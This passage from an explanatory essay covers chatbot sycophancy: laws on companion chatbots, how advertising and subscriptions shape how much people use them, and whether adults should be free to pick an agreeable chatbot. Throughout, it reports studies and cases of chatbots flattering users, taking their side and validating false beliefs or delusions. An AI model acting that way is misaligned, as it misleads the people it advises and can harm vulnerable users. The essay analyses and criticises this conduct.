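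These laws mostly deal with emergencies and disclosure. They don't restrict how companies train chatbots or require tests for sycophancy. An early draft of SB 243 would have made companies take reasonable steps to keep companion chatbots from encouraging more use, but legislators removed that part. The remaining rules may help less than they appear to. In Cheng and colleagues' research, telling people that advice came from an AI did not reduce the effects of flattery. A reminder every three hours would probably have reached nobody in the MIT experiment, where the most active participant used the chatbot for 28 minutes a day. The suicide procedures and the reports are more promising. They apply to the cases where a bad answer can do the most damage, and the reports will give outsiders figures that companies now publish only when they choose to.

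### Advertising

How a company earns money can also affect how it tunes a chatbot. A subscriber pays the same amount whether she opens ChatGPT five times a month or a hundred, and each extra answer uses computing power that OpenAI has to pay for. With advertising, every extra conversation is another chance to show an ad. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman's code red delayed OpenAI's advertising plans. But in February 2026 the company began testing ads in the United States on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan.

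OpenAI said that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it did not optimize for time spent. Even if it kept both commitments, it would still have an incentive to increase daily use, because more daily users means more ads. Anthropic said the same month that it would keep Claude free of ads, arguing that ads would give it a reason to maximize time spent and return visits, when the most useful conversation might be a short one. Subscriptions don't completely remove the problem, since a subscriber who feels attached to a chatbot is less likely to cancel.

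### Should adults be free to choose a chatbot that agrees with them?

In 2020, when OpenAI was debating Replika, some of its staff argued that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. OpenAI made a similar argument when it retired GPT-4o, promising a version of ChatGPT based on "treating adults like adults". This argument has considerable merit. People choose friends, novels and radio hosts partly because they find them agreeable, and they don't have to prove that these choices improve their lives. Picking "Friendly" from a menu is also a more deliberate choice than tapping a thumbs-up, so it is better evidence of what a person wants.

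But choosing a warm chatbot isn't the same as choosing one that is wrong more often. A person who wants comfort after a bad day loses little if the chatbot always takes her side. If she asks the same chatbot the next morning whether to put her savings into a café, she learns almost nothing from its praise, and she may not realize that the setting she chose for comfort also affects its advice.

A company could in principle offer warmth without the agreement. Psychiatrists do something similar when they acknowledge how frightening a patient's delusion is without accepting that it is real, which *Lost in Delusion* (2026) calls "non-collusive empathy". But warmth and agreement are hard to separate in practice. The same paper cites Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that training models to be warmer also made them more likely to validate false beliefs. A company that offers a warmth control should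 therefore measure how often the chatbot endorses users' mistakes at each setting, and tell users the result.

People's preferences are also divided. In an experiment by Hall and Hart that Lee describes, 438 people discussed their own relationship problems with one of three chatbots. Those whose chatbot validated their views enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again, while those whose chatbot challenged them felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed answers. Someone can reasonably prefer comfort to learning sometimes. The study didn't follow people long enough to show whose relationships went better.

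The third group used a popular chatbot with its normal settings, and it affected people much as the validating one did. The argument from choice doesn't justify that default, because those users hadn't chosen it. Most people will probably never choose a chatbot's personality if they treat a personality menu the way Instagram users treated the option to hide like counts.

Choice is also a weaker defence when the chatbot affects the person's ability to choose, as it may for someone developing a delusion, or when other people are harmed. For example, a man might like a chatbot that always takes his side, even if it makes him less willing to apologise to his wife. OpenAI's rule against encouraging dependency limits even an informed adult's choice for this kind of reason. The rule is harder to justify for a housebound person who has few other people to talk to and understands what the chatbot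 is. Whether it is justified for her depends largely on whether the chatbot makes it easier or harder for her to see other people. A company could find out by asking her when she chooses the setting and again a few months later.
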